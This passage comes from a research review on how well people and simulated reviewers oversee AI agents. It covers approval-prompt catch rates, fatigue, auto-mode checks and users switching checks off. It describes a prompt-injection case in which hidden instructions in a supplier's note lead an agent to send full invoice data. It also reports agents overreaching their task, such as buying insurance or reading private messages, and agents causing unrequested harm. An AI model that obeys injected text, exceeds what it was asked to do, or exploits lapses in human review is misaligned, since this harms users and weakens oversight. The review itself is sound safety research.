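| Claude Opus 4 | 32.6 | 44.9 | 73.4 | 13.9 points | 59.2 |

More capable models were not reliably more faithful. GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old model, was considerably more faithful than Claude Opus 4. Among OpenAI's models, faithfulness rose with capability, but the other families showed no reliable trend, so researchers can't assume that a newer model is a better stand-in.

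The index can also be a poor guide to which simulator to use. Gemini 2.5 Flash doesn't write much like a customer, but the agent's success rates with it were almost as close to its rates with people as the rates with a second group of people were. GPT-5.1 has a much higher index, but the gap between its success rates and the human ones was twice as large. For a simulated reviewer, the catch rate would be the most important component, and overly polite refusals would hardly matter.

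The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with real people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with one. It was lower with four models trained specifically to imitate people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the models' trouble following the role-play instructions.

The team looked closely at GPT-5.1's ratings. On a three-point question about whether the agent seemed human-like, the model gave ratings 1.11 points higher than people did, or 55% of the scale's range. It also gave higher ratings than people did for willingness to use the agent again, but slightly lower ones for whether the agent had completed the task.

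In a test on 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini received instructions to behave more like a person by revealing information gradually, varying its tone and showing frustration. Its polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%. But its expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%, and the index dropped from 70.9 to 64.6.

The final data include only the human conversations that passed a quality screen by GPT-5, which may make the simulators look better than they are. In a check of 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected six of the 40 that one of the researchers considered acceptable. If it tended to reject terse or careless people, the published human baseline underrepresents such customers.

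### Differences between models, tasks and speakers

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) also used τ-bench, running its shop tasks with GPT-4o as the agent. The agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% of the time when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Anyone comparing the two figures could easily conclude that the agent had improved, although it was the same in both cases.

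The team then had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria attempt 18 of the tasks, chosen to cover six levels of difficulty, measured by how many times the agent succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer. On the hardest tasks, which the agent had failed in all five simulated runs, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with American participants. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with them. The simulation therefore underestimated the agent's success on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on moderate ones.

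Part of the first error probably comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. A task with a long-run success rate of 20% still has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of failing five times in a row. Some of the tasks chosen for scoring zero were therefore probably just unlucky, and even a perfect stand-in would look too pessimistic about those. Luck is less likely to explain the error on moderate tasks. The average over all shop tasks with GPT-4o as the customer was 67.8%, so repeating the runs should tend to raise a score of 60%, not lower it.

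The simulated customers also matched some speakers less closely than others. The average gap between simulated and real success rates was 11.7 points for white Americans who mostly speak Standard American English and 20.3 points for Black Americans who mostly speak African American Vernacular English. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with the first group and 39.4% with the second, a difference that a test with simulated customers would not have revealed. Among participants aged 18 to 34, the gap between simulated and real success rates was 18.9 points for Indians and 13.0 for the speakers of Standard American English.

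Giving the simulated customer a typical local name and a home city reduced the gap by 7.9 points for India but increased it by 8.6 points for Kenya, so a persona can apparently make a stand-in less accurate for the group it describes.

### From customers to reviewers

The numbers from these studies don't apply to approval gates, because a customer wants the agent to succeed, while a reviewer sometimes has to stop it. Zhou and colleagues say that coding and other settings each need their own comparison with people. The lesson about method is still relevant. If changing the simulated customer can move a success rate by nine points, a study that uses one model as the reviewer should at least repeat its main result with several others.

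We can only infer whether a simulated reviewer would approve too much or too little, and the customer studies suggest effects in both directions. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compares 1,856 simulated and 2,124 human conversations with an AI assistant about trips, recipes, gifts and learning a skill. A reviewer as agreeable as the simulated users would approve too much. The simulated users gave positive feedback in 99.6% of conversations, compared with 25% for people, and promised to follow the assistant's advice in 95.6%, compared with 13.6%.

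On the other hand, simulated customers seem to follow their instructions more closely than people do. Seshadri and colleagues blamed the customer alone for 62.2% of 45 failed conversations with people and 40.0% of 45 with simulators. A model standing in for a reviewer could read every line of every command and catch dangers that a hurried developer would miss. The customer studies don't show which of the two effects would be larger in an approval gate.

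Reviewers also find errors by asking questions. In the Wang study, false statements by the assistant turned up more often in the human conversations than in the simulated ones. The researchers attribute this to people asking for specifics, such as a weather forecast or a web link, that exposed the limits of what the assistant knew. The comparison is loose because the human participants used a wider range of assistants and judged their own conversations, while other people judged the simulated ones.

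### Trust in automation

People who work with automated advice make two typical mistakes, which *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes as errors of commission (following wrong advice) and errors of omission (missing a problem that the system did not flag). In an experiment that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites, 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI, and they were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work. A language model might not show this pattern, since it can write a correction about as readily as an approval.

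*Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) reports the closest test of whether models trust automation as people do. The study repeated part of an earlier experiment, Rel-A.I., in which 50 people saw a question and only the beginning of an AI's answer, then chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up themselves. The questions covered five subjects, and the answers opened with strong, moderate or weak confidence, for example "I'm certain it's" or "I'm not sure it's".

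People relied on the confident answers 83% to 90% of the time, depending on the subject, and on the hesitant ones 6% to 15% of the time. Mistral Small, the most accurate stand-in, relied on confident answers only 33% to 53% of the time, and its average error over all 15 combinations of subject and confidence was 22.5 percentage points. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini relied on hesitant answers too often, 66% to 93% of the time. A designer who tested a warning message on these two models would get opposite impressions of how much people trust the agent.

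Relative validity was somewhat better. Qwen 72B had an average error of 30.9 points, but it ranked the 15 combinations in roughly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.87 (1 would be a perfect match). Most of this agreement came from predicting that people trust "I'm certain" more than "I'm not sure", which is the easy part. Differences between subjects were harder to predict. Mistral Small's average error on them was 8.3 points, compared with 4.6 for assuming that the subject makes no difference. Repeating the experiment with new people would give an error of about 3.5 points.

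Wang and Hu tested only open models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, so a leading commercial model might do better. Their experiment also measured trust but not whether it was justified, because the complete answers stayed hidden.

### Tiredness and workload

None of these studies follows a simulated reviewer through hundreds of requests, which would be difficult in practice. If the program opens a new conversation for every request, the model has no memory of earlier ones, so it cannot show fatigue or habituation.

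Keeping all the requests in one long conversation would allow a decline, but perhaps for the wrong reason. *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers* (2026) uses "cognitive fatigue" for the way models follow instructions less well as a text gets longer. One sign is that the model's attention to the original prompt decays. Because this depends on the length of the text, a few very long commands might weaken a model's instruction-following as much as a hundred short ones, and there is no reason to expect the decline to match a person's.

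A researcher could also tell the model to act tired, but this may exaggerate the effect. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) found that models told to be highly susceptible to biases showed strong bias in all six decision problems, including two in which people had shown none. As with Turan's fatigue formula, the researcher puts the effect in, but its size is harder to inspect in an instruction than in a formula. More encouragingly, models in the same experiments reproduced biases that people showed after a mentally demanding conversation, without being told to be highly susceptible to bias.

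Workload is easier to study than fatigue because people can report it. In *Synthetic TLX* (Kuo, Morris and colleagues, 2026), 162 people wrote emails, shopped on a website or solved a mystery with a chatbot, then filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire on mental demand, effort, frustration and similar burdens. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro attempted the same tasks in the role of a person and predicted the scores. The correlation between its predictions and the human averages reached 0.834 in the chatbot task.

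Each task had a basic version, a more complicated version and a version with a worse presentation. Both the people and the model rated the two harder versions as more work than the basic one. But on the website, people found the bad layout more taxing than the complicated purchase, and the model predicted the opposite. The model also reversed the order in the email task, though the human difference there was only marginal. A team that relied on these predictions to improve an approval screen might simplify the decisions even though the layout was the bigger burden.

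Kuo's team reduced the errors by fitting a straight line that converts the model's scores to the human scale. They fitted and tested the line on the same data, so it may work less well on a new task. A rising straight line also can't change which of two versions scores higher, so it wouldn't correct the mistake about the website.

### Model judges and human judges

Debate research tests whether a judge who knows less than the AI systems can still reach the truth. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question and the judge decides which is right. In consultancy, the usual comparison method, a single system argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time. Human judges are expensive, so many researchers use a weaker language model instead.

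Using language models in place of people sometimes leads to the same conclusion. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that in earlier experiments, both human and model judges were more accurate under debate than under consultancy.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment in which the agreement did not hold. In it, 507 people judged claims about little-known scientific and technical developments. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy made no significant difference. Claude Sonnet 4 started at about 85%, presumably because it had learned many of the answers in training, and scored 79% after debate, a drop just short of statistical significance.

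To make the models more like uninformed people, the team also assigned them true or false general beliefs about each topic. With false beliefs, Sonnet 4 began at 13.1% accuracy and fell to 8.1% after debate. With true beliefs, it rose from 91.4% to 93.4%. Accuracy across both groups fell from 52.3% to 50.8%, so a researcher using this model in place of people would have concluded that debate doesn't help. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given the same kinds of belief, improved from 50.3% to 60.1%, much closer to the human result, but a researcher could not have known which model to rely on without the human data.

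A model judge can also be too accurate to stand in for people. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 people with mainstream or sceptical views judge claims about COVID-19. After debate, their accuracy was 70.1%. Model judges with matching personas reached 78.5%, and a model without a persona reached 69.8%. Rahman's team sees the persona judges as promising supervisors. Higher accuracy is an advantage in that role, but as predictions of human accuracy, the persona judges' results are 8.4 points too high. The model without a persona came within 0.3 points of human accuracy, though it may have made different mistakes.

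There is also no standard way to correct for how generous model ratings are. In *Debatable Intelligence* (2025), which compares ratings of debate speeches, strong models tended to give lower scores than people. Some models agreed with the human raters as well as the raters agreed with one another, and the small Qwen-7B did better than GPT-4o. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites research in which strong model judges matched human preferences over 80% of the time but favoured longer answers and answers they had written themselves. If the same model plays both the agent and the reviewer, its preference for its own answers could raise the approval rate for a reason that would not apply to human reviewers.

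### Piloting with models and checking with people

The method's main advantage is that it is fast and cheap. One part of Wang and Hu's analysis, covering thousands of prompts, took about seven minutes on a single graphics processor. A team can therefore try dozens of approval screens this way before paying people to test any of them.

Simulation can reveal some design faults even when the models don't imitate people faithfully. In the shopping task, Gemini reported being blocked by a disabled "Sign Up" button because it had missed the requirement to verify the address first. An approval screen might have a similar fault, such as a refusal that doesn't register until the reviewer types a reason. Kuo and colleagues suggest using simulation to remove such problems before a study with people, so that participants spend their time on a mature design.

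Realism may improve when the model has data about real people. Wang and Hu cite recent research on survey substitutes in which agents based on interviews with real people reproduced some of those people's survey answers and experimental results. They also cite an audit in which simulated respondents exaggerated the differences between demographic groups. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, compared GPT-4o with 30 people and found hints of bias and shallow judgment, but they present this as a case study in method, not a verdict on simulated participants.

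Zhou and colleagues recommend ranking agents by first using simulators for a broad comparison and then having people complete a smaller set of tasks, with easy and hard ones from every domain. Researchers should report whether the ranking stays the same with people. They should also keep the human conversations they use to improve a simulator separate from those they use to test it.

The same procedure would suit oversight designs. A team could test 20 designs on a reviewer model, then give people the same requests under four or five of them. The four or five should include one or two that the model ranked low, because the team can't find out whether the model rejected a good design by testing only the winners. The team should compare catch rates and false alarms separately, since a reviewer model that refuses too many requests can still have an excellent catch rate. If they adjust the model's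 numbers to fit the human ones, they should derive the adjustment from some designs and test it on others. An hour-long session with people would calibrate the model only for the first hour of reviewing, and predictions about the third month would need human data from much later in the job.

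## Experiments with human reviewers

Turan presents the simulated approval gate as groundwork for a study that would measure how real reviewers tire and replace the simulation's assumed fatigue curve with the measured one. In August 2026, two months after Turan's paper, Anthropic published an experiment that provides two points on such a curve. Other researchers have tested how well people review approval prompts and check finished work, mostly with much smaller groups. Average catch rates in these experiments range from 14% to 76%, depending on what the reviewers expected, what the screen showed them and how well the mistake was hidden.

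### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic used a planted-fault test, which puts a known error into the material a reviewer is checking to see whether the reviewer catches it. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers, whom Anthropic describes as developers, for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

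Only 143 of the 1,053 testers refused the command, a catch rate of 13.6% (95% interval about 11.5% to 15.7%). The automated check in auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic reports that people caught about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate did not change much.

Turan's formula, with C = 25, falls from 100% to 50% by the 50th review and to 20% by the 65th. This proportional drop is fairly close to the testers' drop of about 70%, but the formula's starting level is about six times theirs.

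Correcting the error in the starting level leaves Turan's best threshold unchanged but greatly reduces its advantage. Multiplying every reliability by 0.17, to match the testers' early rate, also multiplies the share of danger stopped by 0.17 at every threshold. The danger let through rises from 42% to 90% at the best threshold, and from 57% to 93% when the guard escalates everything, so the advantage of the better policy shrinks from 15 percentage points to less than three. The simulation may have ranked the policies correctly, but an organisation that relied on its numbers would focus on tuning the threshold when the main problem was that even fresh reviewers missed most of the danger.

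The evidence for the decline is weaker than that for the overall rate. Each tester saw one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic does not state whether the command's position was random or how many testers reached 50 prompts. If people who click quickly get through more prompts, part of the drop could reflect differences between testers rather than fatigue.

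The comparison with auto mode has other limits. Anthropic was testing its own product and published the result in the announcement that made auto mode the default. The article gives no false-alarm rate for either side of the experiment, and a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%. At one customer, the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of sessions include a block, but Anthropic doesn't say how many of those blocks were mistaken.

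The testers also had no files of their own to lose, which may have made them careless, but knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Only a very large bias would change the conclusion. If developers protecting their own work were three times as vigilant as the testers, they would catch 41% of such commands, still less than half the share that the check caught.

### Commands that both people and the check missed

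Anthropic reports that the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed 6 that testers refused. The other figures in this table are calculated from the reported ones by subtraction.

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers refused 15% of the commands that the check blocked (137 of 937), but only 5% of those it allowed (6 of 116). If testers and the check made mistakes independently, testers would have refused about 16 of the 116. A shortfall this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, so some commands were probably hard for both to recognise.

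Simulations often leave out the possibility that the same things will fool both a program and a person. Turan's fatigue formula doesn't allow for this, and neither does the constant 90% that Chatrath and colleagues assume.

The effect of the omission depends on how a design combines the two layers. Suppose a person reviews every command that the check allows. Based on the product of the two miss rates, the layers together should stop 90.5% of the dangerous commands, but the actual counts give 943 of 1,053, or 89.6%. Adding the person raises the share stopped by 0.6 percentage points instead of the predicted 1.5.

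Suppose the check only flags commands and a person has the final say. This design stops a command only if the check flags it and the person rejects it, which happened for 137 of the 1,053 commands, or 13%. Assuming the two decisions are independent gives a slightly low estimate of 12%. Reviewers would approve most of the commands the check flags if they paid no more attention to a flagged prompt than these testers paid to an ordinary one. A designer would label flagged prompts and show far fewer prompts overall. Both changes might help a lot, but the experiment didn't test them.

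### Reviewers who expect danger

*Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, from scalex.dev, analyses more than 40,000 runs of a browser game in which players approved or refused a coding agent's commands under time pressure. Players caught about two-thirds of the threats, roughly five times the rate in Anthropic's experiment.

However, the game warned players about threats, which made up about 34% of the commands. Somebody who has just refused to let an agent steal a password will probably read the next prompt more carefully than somebody who has approved 40 harmless ones. Players still got worse towards the end of a run, though this may have been because of time pressure rather than tiredness.

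Players missed 12% of the obviously destructive commands, such as erasing the whole disk, but 35% of those that reached outside the task, for example to read stored credentials. Almost 65% approved "npm run analyze", which normally runs a harmless script, even though the agent's log just above the prompt showed that this script would send data to an outside address. Some players scored well by refusing too much. While 35% of players caught every threat, only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

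Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people who did not work in software supervise a scripted assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of this overreach.

Another group first set their own rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. This group blocked only 40% of the overreach. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 67% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed every action.

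A simulation could easily have failed to show this difference. The rules automatically blocked 31 of the group's 245 overreach actions and sent 199 to the participants. If these participants had refused requests as often as the approve-everything group, which had no rules, the design would have blocked 61% of the overreach. A simulation that used the approve-everything group's catch rate would have shown the two designs performing about equally, when the real difference was 20 percentage points.

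Yan's comparison calls for some caution because later recruits all went into the group with rules, so the assignment was not fully random. Some of the overreach was also mild, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly everyone allowed. Still, people who wrote rules seem to have treated "ask" as permission to decide later, and then decided more leniently than people who had never written a rule. A designer could hardly have known to build this pattern into a reviewer model.

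### The same request on different screens

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studied requests that are dangerous because of earlier steps. In the main example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient, the tool and the file name all look fine.

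The team recruited 80 volunteers, divided them among four versions of the approval screen, and had each volunteer decide on 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 s |
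| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 s |

A simulation with one fixed catch rate would give all four screens the same score, although people caught far more with the last than with the first. The extra safety also takes more reviewer time, which a simulation could include once somebody had measured it. At the median review times, 100 requests a day would take about 27 minutes with the shortest description and 55 minutes with the screen arranged around the consequence.

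Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Rearranging the same facts reduced unsafe approvals by a further 7.9 percentage points after statistical adjustment. But with 20 people per screen, the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more, so Hossain and colleagues could not rule out that rearranging the facts made no difference. They also warn that results may change when violations are rare, because people may get used to approving.

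### Finished work that looks right

People have more time when they review an agent's finished work than when they answer a permission prompt. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks each, and a coding agent to do them. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the automatic checks in two, and passed them in the other two despite containing a silent defect. Participants were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

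Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of the 71 usable cases, or 39%. The average hides a very wide range.

| Silent defect | Fixed | Average confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Merged back-to-back classes in a timetable | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Left people off the list for a second class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Kept a machine's first status report, not its latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Kept a member's first listed request, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
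| Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Ignored refunds in a customer's bill | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

Reviewers were about as confident on the defect that one person in 12 fixed as on defects that three or four times as many fixed. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 on 79% of the missed defects that had a valid rating. An organisation therefore couldn't find its weak reviews by asking reviewers how sure they were. Time spent was a better indicator, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where reviewers resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't.

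Participants did some checking beyond what the study required in 65 of the 71 cases, so laziness alone does not explain the defects they missed. In 40 cases they examined a risk connected to the task's requirements, and in 35 they produced evidence that could have revealed the defect. They recognised the defect in 30 of those 35 cases and fixed it in 26. Two more fixes came from less targeted checking. In the billing task, for instance, rerunning the supplied example did not reveal the defect, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have shown that the balance wasn't zero. A reviewer model that bases its predictions on time spent or tests run could therefore easily overestimate the catch rate.

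Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. They saw the results of their first three tasks before starting the next three, and some said this made them more suspicious. Turan's formula does not account for such an improvement.

The extra care may not last long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues call this suggestive, since only six people contributed to the second figure. If the pattern holds, a single correct task may restore a reviewer's trust, and the average catch rate would depend on the order in which correct and defective work arrives.

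A clearer presentation of the agent's work doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check a web-browsing agent called Magentic-UI. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants used the agent to compare the price of an aquarium's annual passes with that of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common fault was that the agent had guessed the youth price, and only half of the people affected noticed.

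The second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. Participants caught 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The comparison is rough because the two formats were used for different tasks, but participants often justified accepting a wrong answer by saying the agent's process looked reasonable.

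The researchers then built a new interface around the requirements and assumptions, and had a new group of participants compare it with the original on eight tasks. Overall accuracy was 77.1% with the new interface and 72.9% with the old one, a difference of two judgments out of 48. The published averages for the separate groups of answers imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either interface, and that the gain came entirely from rejecting two fewer correct answers with the new one.

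Participants took 230 seconds to catch an error with the new interface, down from 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. Faster review is useful, particularly for reviewers with long queues, but a designer who judged the interface by speed and confidence alone would have overestimated its success and might have decided to show reviewers more work as a result.

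### Simplified tasks that gave the wrong answer

Researchers who study AI explanations had already encountered the problem of unrealistic tests. An explanation might be a list of reasons for an AI's recommendation or a set of similar examples. Many studies tested explanations with a proxy task, a convenient substitute for the decision that matters. A common proxy task is predicting what the AI will say.

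In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) compared a proxy task with a real decision in two experiments that used the same photographs of food. In the proxy experiment, 183 people predicted whether the AI would judge a meal to be above a certain fat content. In the decision experiment, 102 people made that judgment themselves, most with the AI's advice. Some of the AI's explanations showed photographs of similar meals, and others listed the ingredients it had recognised.

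In the proxy task, people were equally accurate with both kinds of explanation, and 62% preferred the photographs. When they made the decision themselves, 63% preferred the ingredient lists, but when the AI gave wrong advice, they were right 63% of the time with photographs and 48% with ingredient lists. The proxy task did not reveal this difference, and choosing the explanation people preferred in the real task would have meant choosing the worse one.

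Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the proxy task forced people to study explanations they would otherwise have skimmed. In an extra study, 11 people did the real task while thinking aloud, and most preferred the photographs, as in the proxy task. Talking may have made them think harder than usual. Grunde-McLaughlin's team also encouraged participants to think aloud in their first two studies, so ordinary users might notice even fewer of the agent's errors.

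An experiment with professionals and a real task can still mislead if other details are wrong. In an earlier study by Jesus and colleagues, three fraud analysts reviewed online purchases more accurately when they saw explanations of a computer's risk score. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) repeated the work with the same analysts and purchases they hadn't seen before, in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*. The researchers changed the share of fraud from an artificial 50% to the actual 15% and let analysts pass doubtful cases to a senior colleague, as in their normal job. They also added random and irrelevant explanations to test whether any explanation at all would have an effect.

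They also replaced accuracy with a measure of money:

**regret = revenue lost through wrong decisions / revenue that perfect decisions would bring in**

The change matters because an analyst who approves everything catches no fraud, yet is right 50% of the time in the artificial sample and 85% of the time at the actual fraud rate. Accuracy also gives a mistake on a $10 purchase the same weight as one on a $1,000 purchase. Under the more realistic conditions, Amarasinghe and colleagues found no evidence that the explanations helped. They changed several things at once, so it is unclear which change removed the benefit.

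Like the earlier fraud experiment, the studies by Yan and by Hossain and colleagues included a large share of requests that reviewers should have refused, at 39% and 50% respectively. The studies' rankings of designs could change in a job where such requests are rare.

### What a single session leaves artificial

The main advantage of an experiment with people over a simulated deployment is that it can produce behaviour its designer did not expect, because nobody has to write the reviewer's decisions in advance. Yan's result is a good example. However, most of the setting in such an experiment is still invented.

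| Experiment | Work to review | Reviewers | Length | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Coding in a test environment, one planted command | Paid testers | One session | None |
| Yan | A scripted day with 18 actions | Paid participants from outside software | About 11 minutes | None |
| Hossain and colleagues | 12 prepared requests, half unsafe | Unpaid volunteers | About 20 minutes | None |
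| Dissanayake and colleagues | Six short Python tasks with prepared defects | Paid participants who knew some Python | One session | None |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, final study | Eight saved agent runs | Technology company employees | One hour | None |
| Amarasinghe and colleagues | Past purchases at the actual fraud rate | Professional fraud analysts | 500 purchases per condition | Calculated from purchase values |

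The conditions of an experiment can affect how carefully people review an agent's actions. One of Dissanayake's participants said that the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would have checked a serious one more. But participants in a laboratory may also check more than developers would, because judging the agent is their only task, while developers answer permission prompts in the middle of other work. There is no particular reason to expect these two effects to cancel out.

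Planted-fault tests also trade realism against cost. With one yes-or-no result per tester, Anthropic needed over a thousand people to get an interval about four percentage points wide. Planting ten commands per session would produce as many results from 106 people, but anyone who noticed one would start looking for the others, and the experiment would then measure how vigilant people are when they know about the test. Hiring more people avoids this problem but doesn't lengthen the session, and none of these experiments measures how the same reviewer behaves after months with an agent.

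The results are most useful in a simulation as alternative values for the catch rate. At the 76% catch rate from Hossain's best screen, a rule that escalates 90% of dangerous actions lets 32% of all dangerous actions through, compared with 88% at the rate Anthropic measured. A designer has to decide which group the real reviewers will resemble. Anthropic's testers are probably the closer match for a developer who approves routine commands all day, but those testers saw a clearly dangerous command in every session, presumably far more often than most developers do.

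## Evidence from agents in live use

Researchers who plant mistakes can measure how often people catch them, because they know which items are wrong. Records of real use cover months of ordinary work by people whose own files are at risk, but they seldom show which approved actions were dangerous.

### Approval rates and attention

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. However, users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval. Anthropic suggests that many people approve individual commands by reflex.

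But if most prompts are safe, as Anthropic also thinks likely, the approval rate contains almost no information about the catch rate. Let *d* be the share of prompts that are dangerous, *c* the catch rate, and *f* the share of safe requests that users refuse anyway, perhaps because a command is pointless or slow. The share of prompts that users refuse is

**d·c + (1 − d)·f**

Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is for a dangerous command and users refuse 2.9% of the safe ones. The approval rate would then be 97.0% if users caught every dangerous command and 97.1% if they caught none. The rise from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret, because it could reflect fading attention or newer models that propose fewer unwanted commands.

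The rejected plans show that people don't simply accept whatever the agent proposes. But a developer who rejects a plan may just want a better one, so the 39% figure doesn't measure how often developers catch problems. Experiments such as Anthropic's test with 1,053 paid testers provide stronger evidence of inattention.

### Users who switch the checks off

The approval rate also excludes actions that ran without a prompt. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some time bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions start with the checks off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written standing rules that let certain shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules are very broad. For example, a rule that allows any Python command also allows a Python script that deletes a folder.

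Simulations of approval gates rarely include this behaviour. If the gate is off for a share *b* of dangerous actions, the share that gets through rises from 1 − e·c to

**1 − (1 − b)·e·c**

With *e* and *c* both at 0.9, a *b* of 0.25 raises the figure from 19% to 39%. Setting *b* to 0.25 assumes that danger is spread evenly over sessions, which may be wrong. The true value could be higher if people who switch off the checks are running longer and riskier jobs, or lower if they are working in a sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent can do little damage.

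The oversight design can change *b*, because frequent prompts give people a reason to switch them off. If a designer raises *e* from 0.7 to 0.95, the catch rate stays the same, and *b* was 10% before the change, the stricter rule stops more danger only if *b* stays below about 34%. A simulation in which nobody can switch the prompts off will always favour the stricter rule, unless it assumes that extra prompts lower the catch rate.

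*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of these, and uninformative approval prompts in 31. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains. The reports can't show how often automatic approval leads to an accident, because they cover only cases where something went wrong.

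Experienced users also let agents run without manual approval more often than beginners do, and interrupt them more. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions rose too, from 5% of turns among people with about ten sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it next stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when necessary.

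That may be right, but the interruptions are weak evidence of vigilance against danger. Users most often interrupted to provide missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. And the approval figures cover only people who joined after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the study's publication in February averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have trusted the agent more from the start.

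### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic compared real sessions under manual approval with real sessions in auto mode, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review. All came from accounts that had opted in to data use. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. A severity of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database. Harm of severity 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

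These percentages depend on which sessions the pipeline flags. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, of which 63 contained serious harm, and the pipeline flagged all 63. If it flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions overall, the results would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally safe. If it instead flagged a larger share of manual sessions, the percentages would understate auto mode's advantage. Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions the pipeline flagged in each mode or what share of all sessions they made up.

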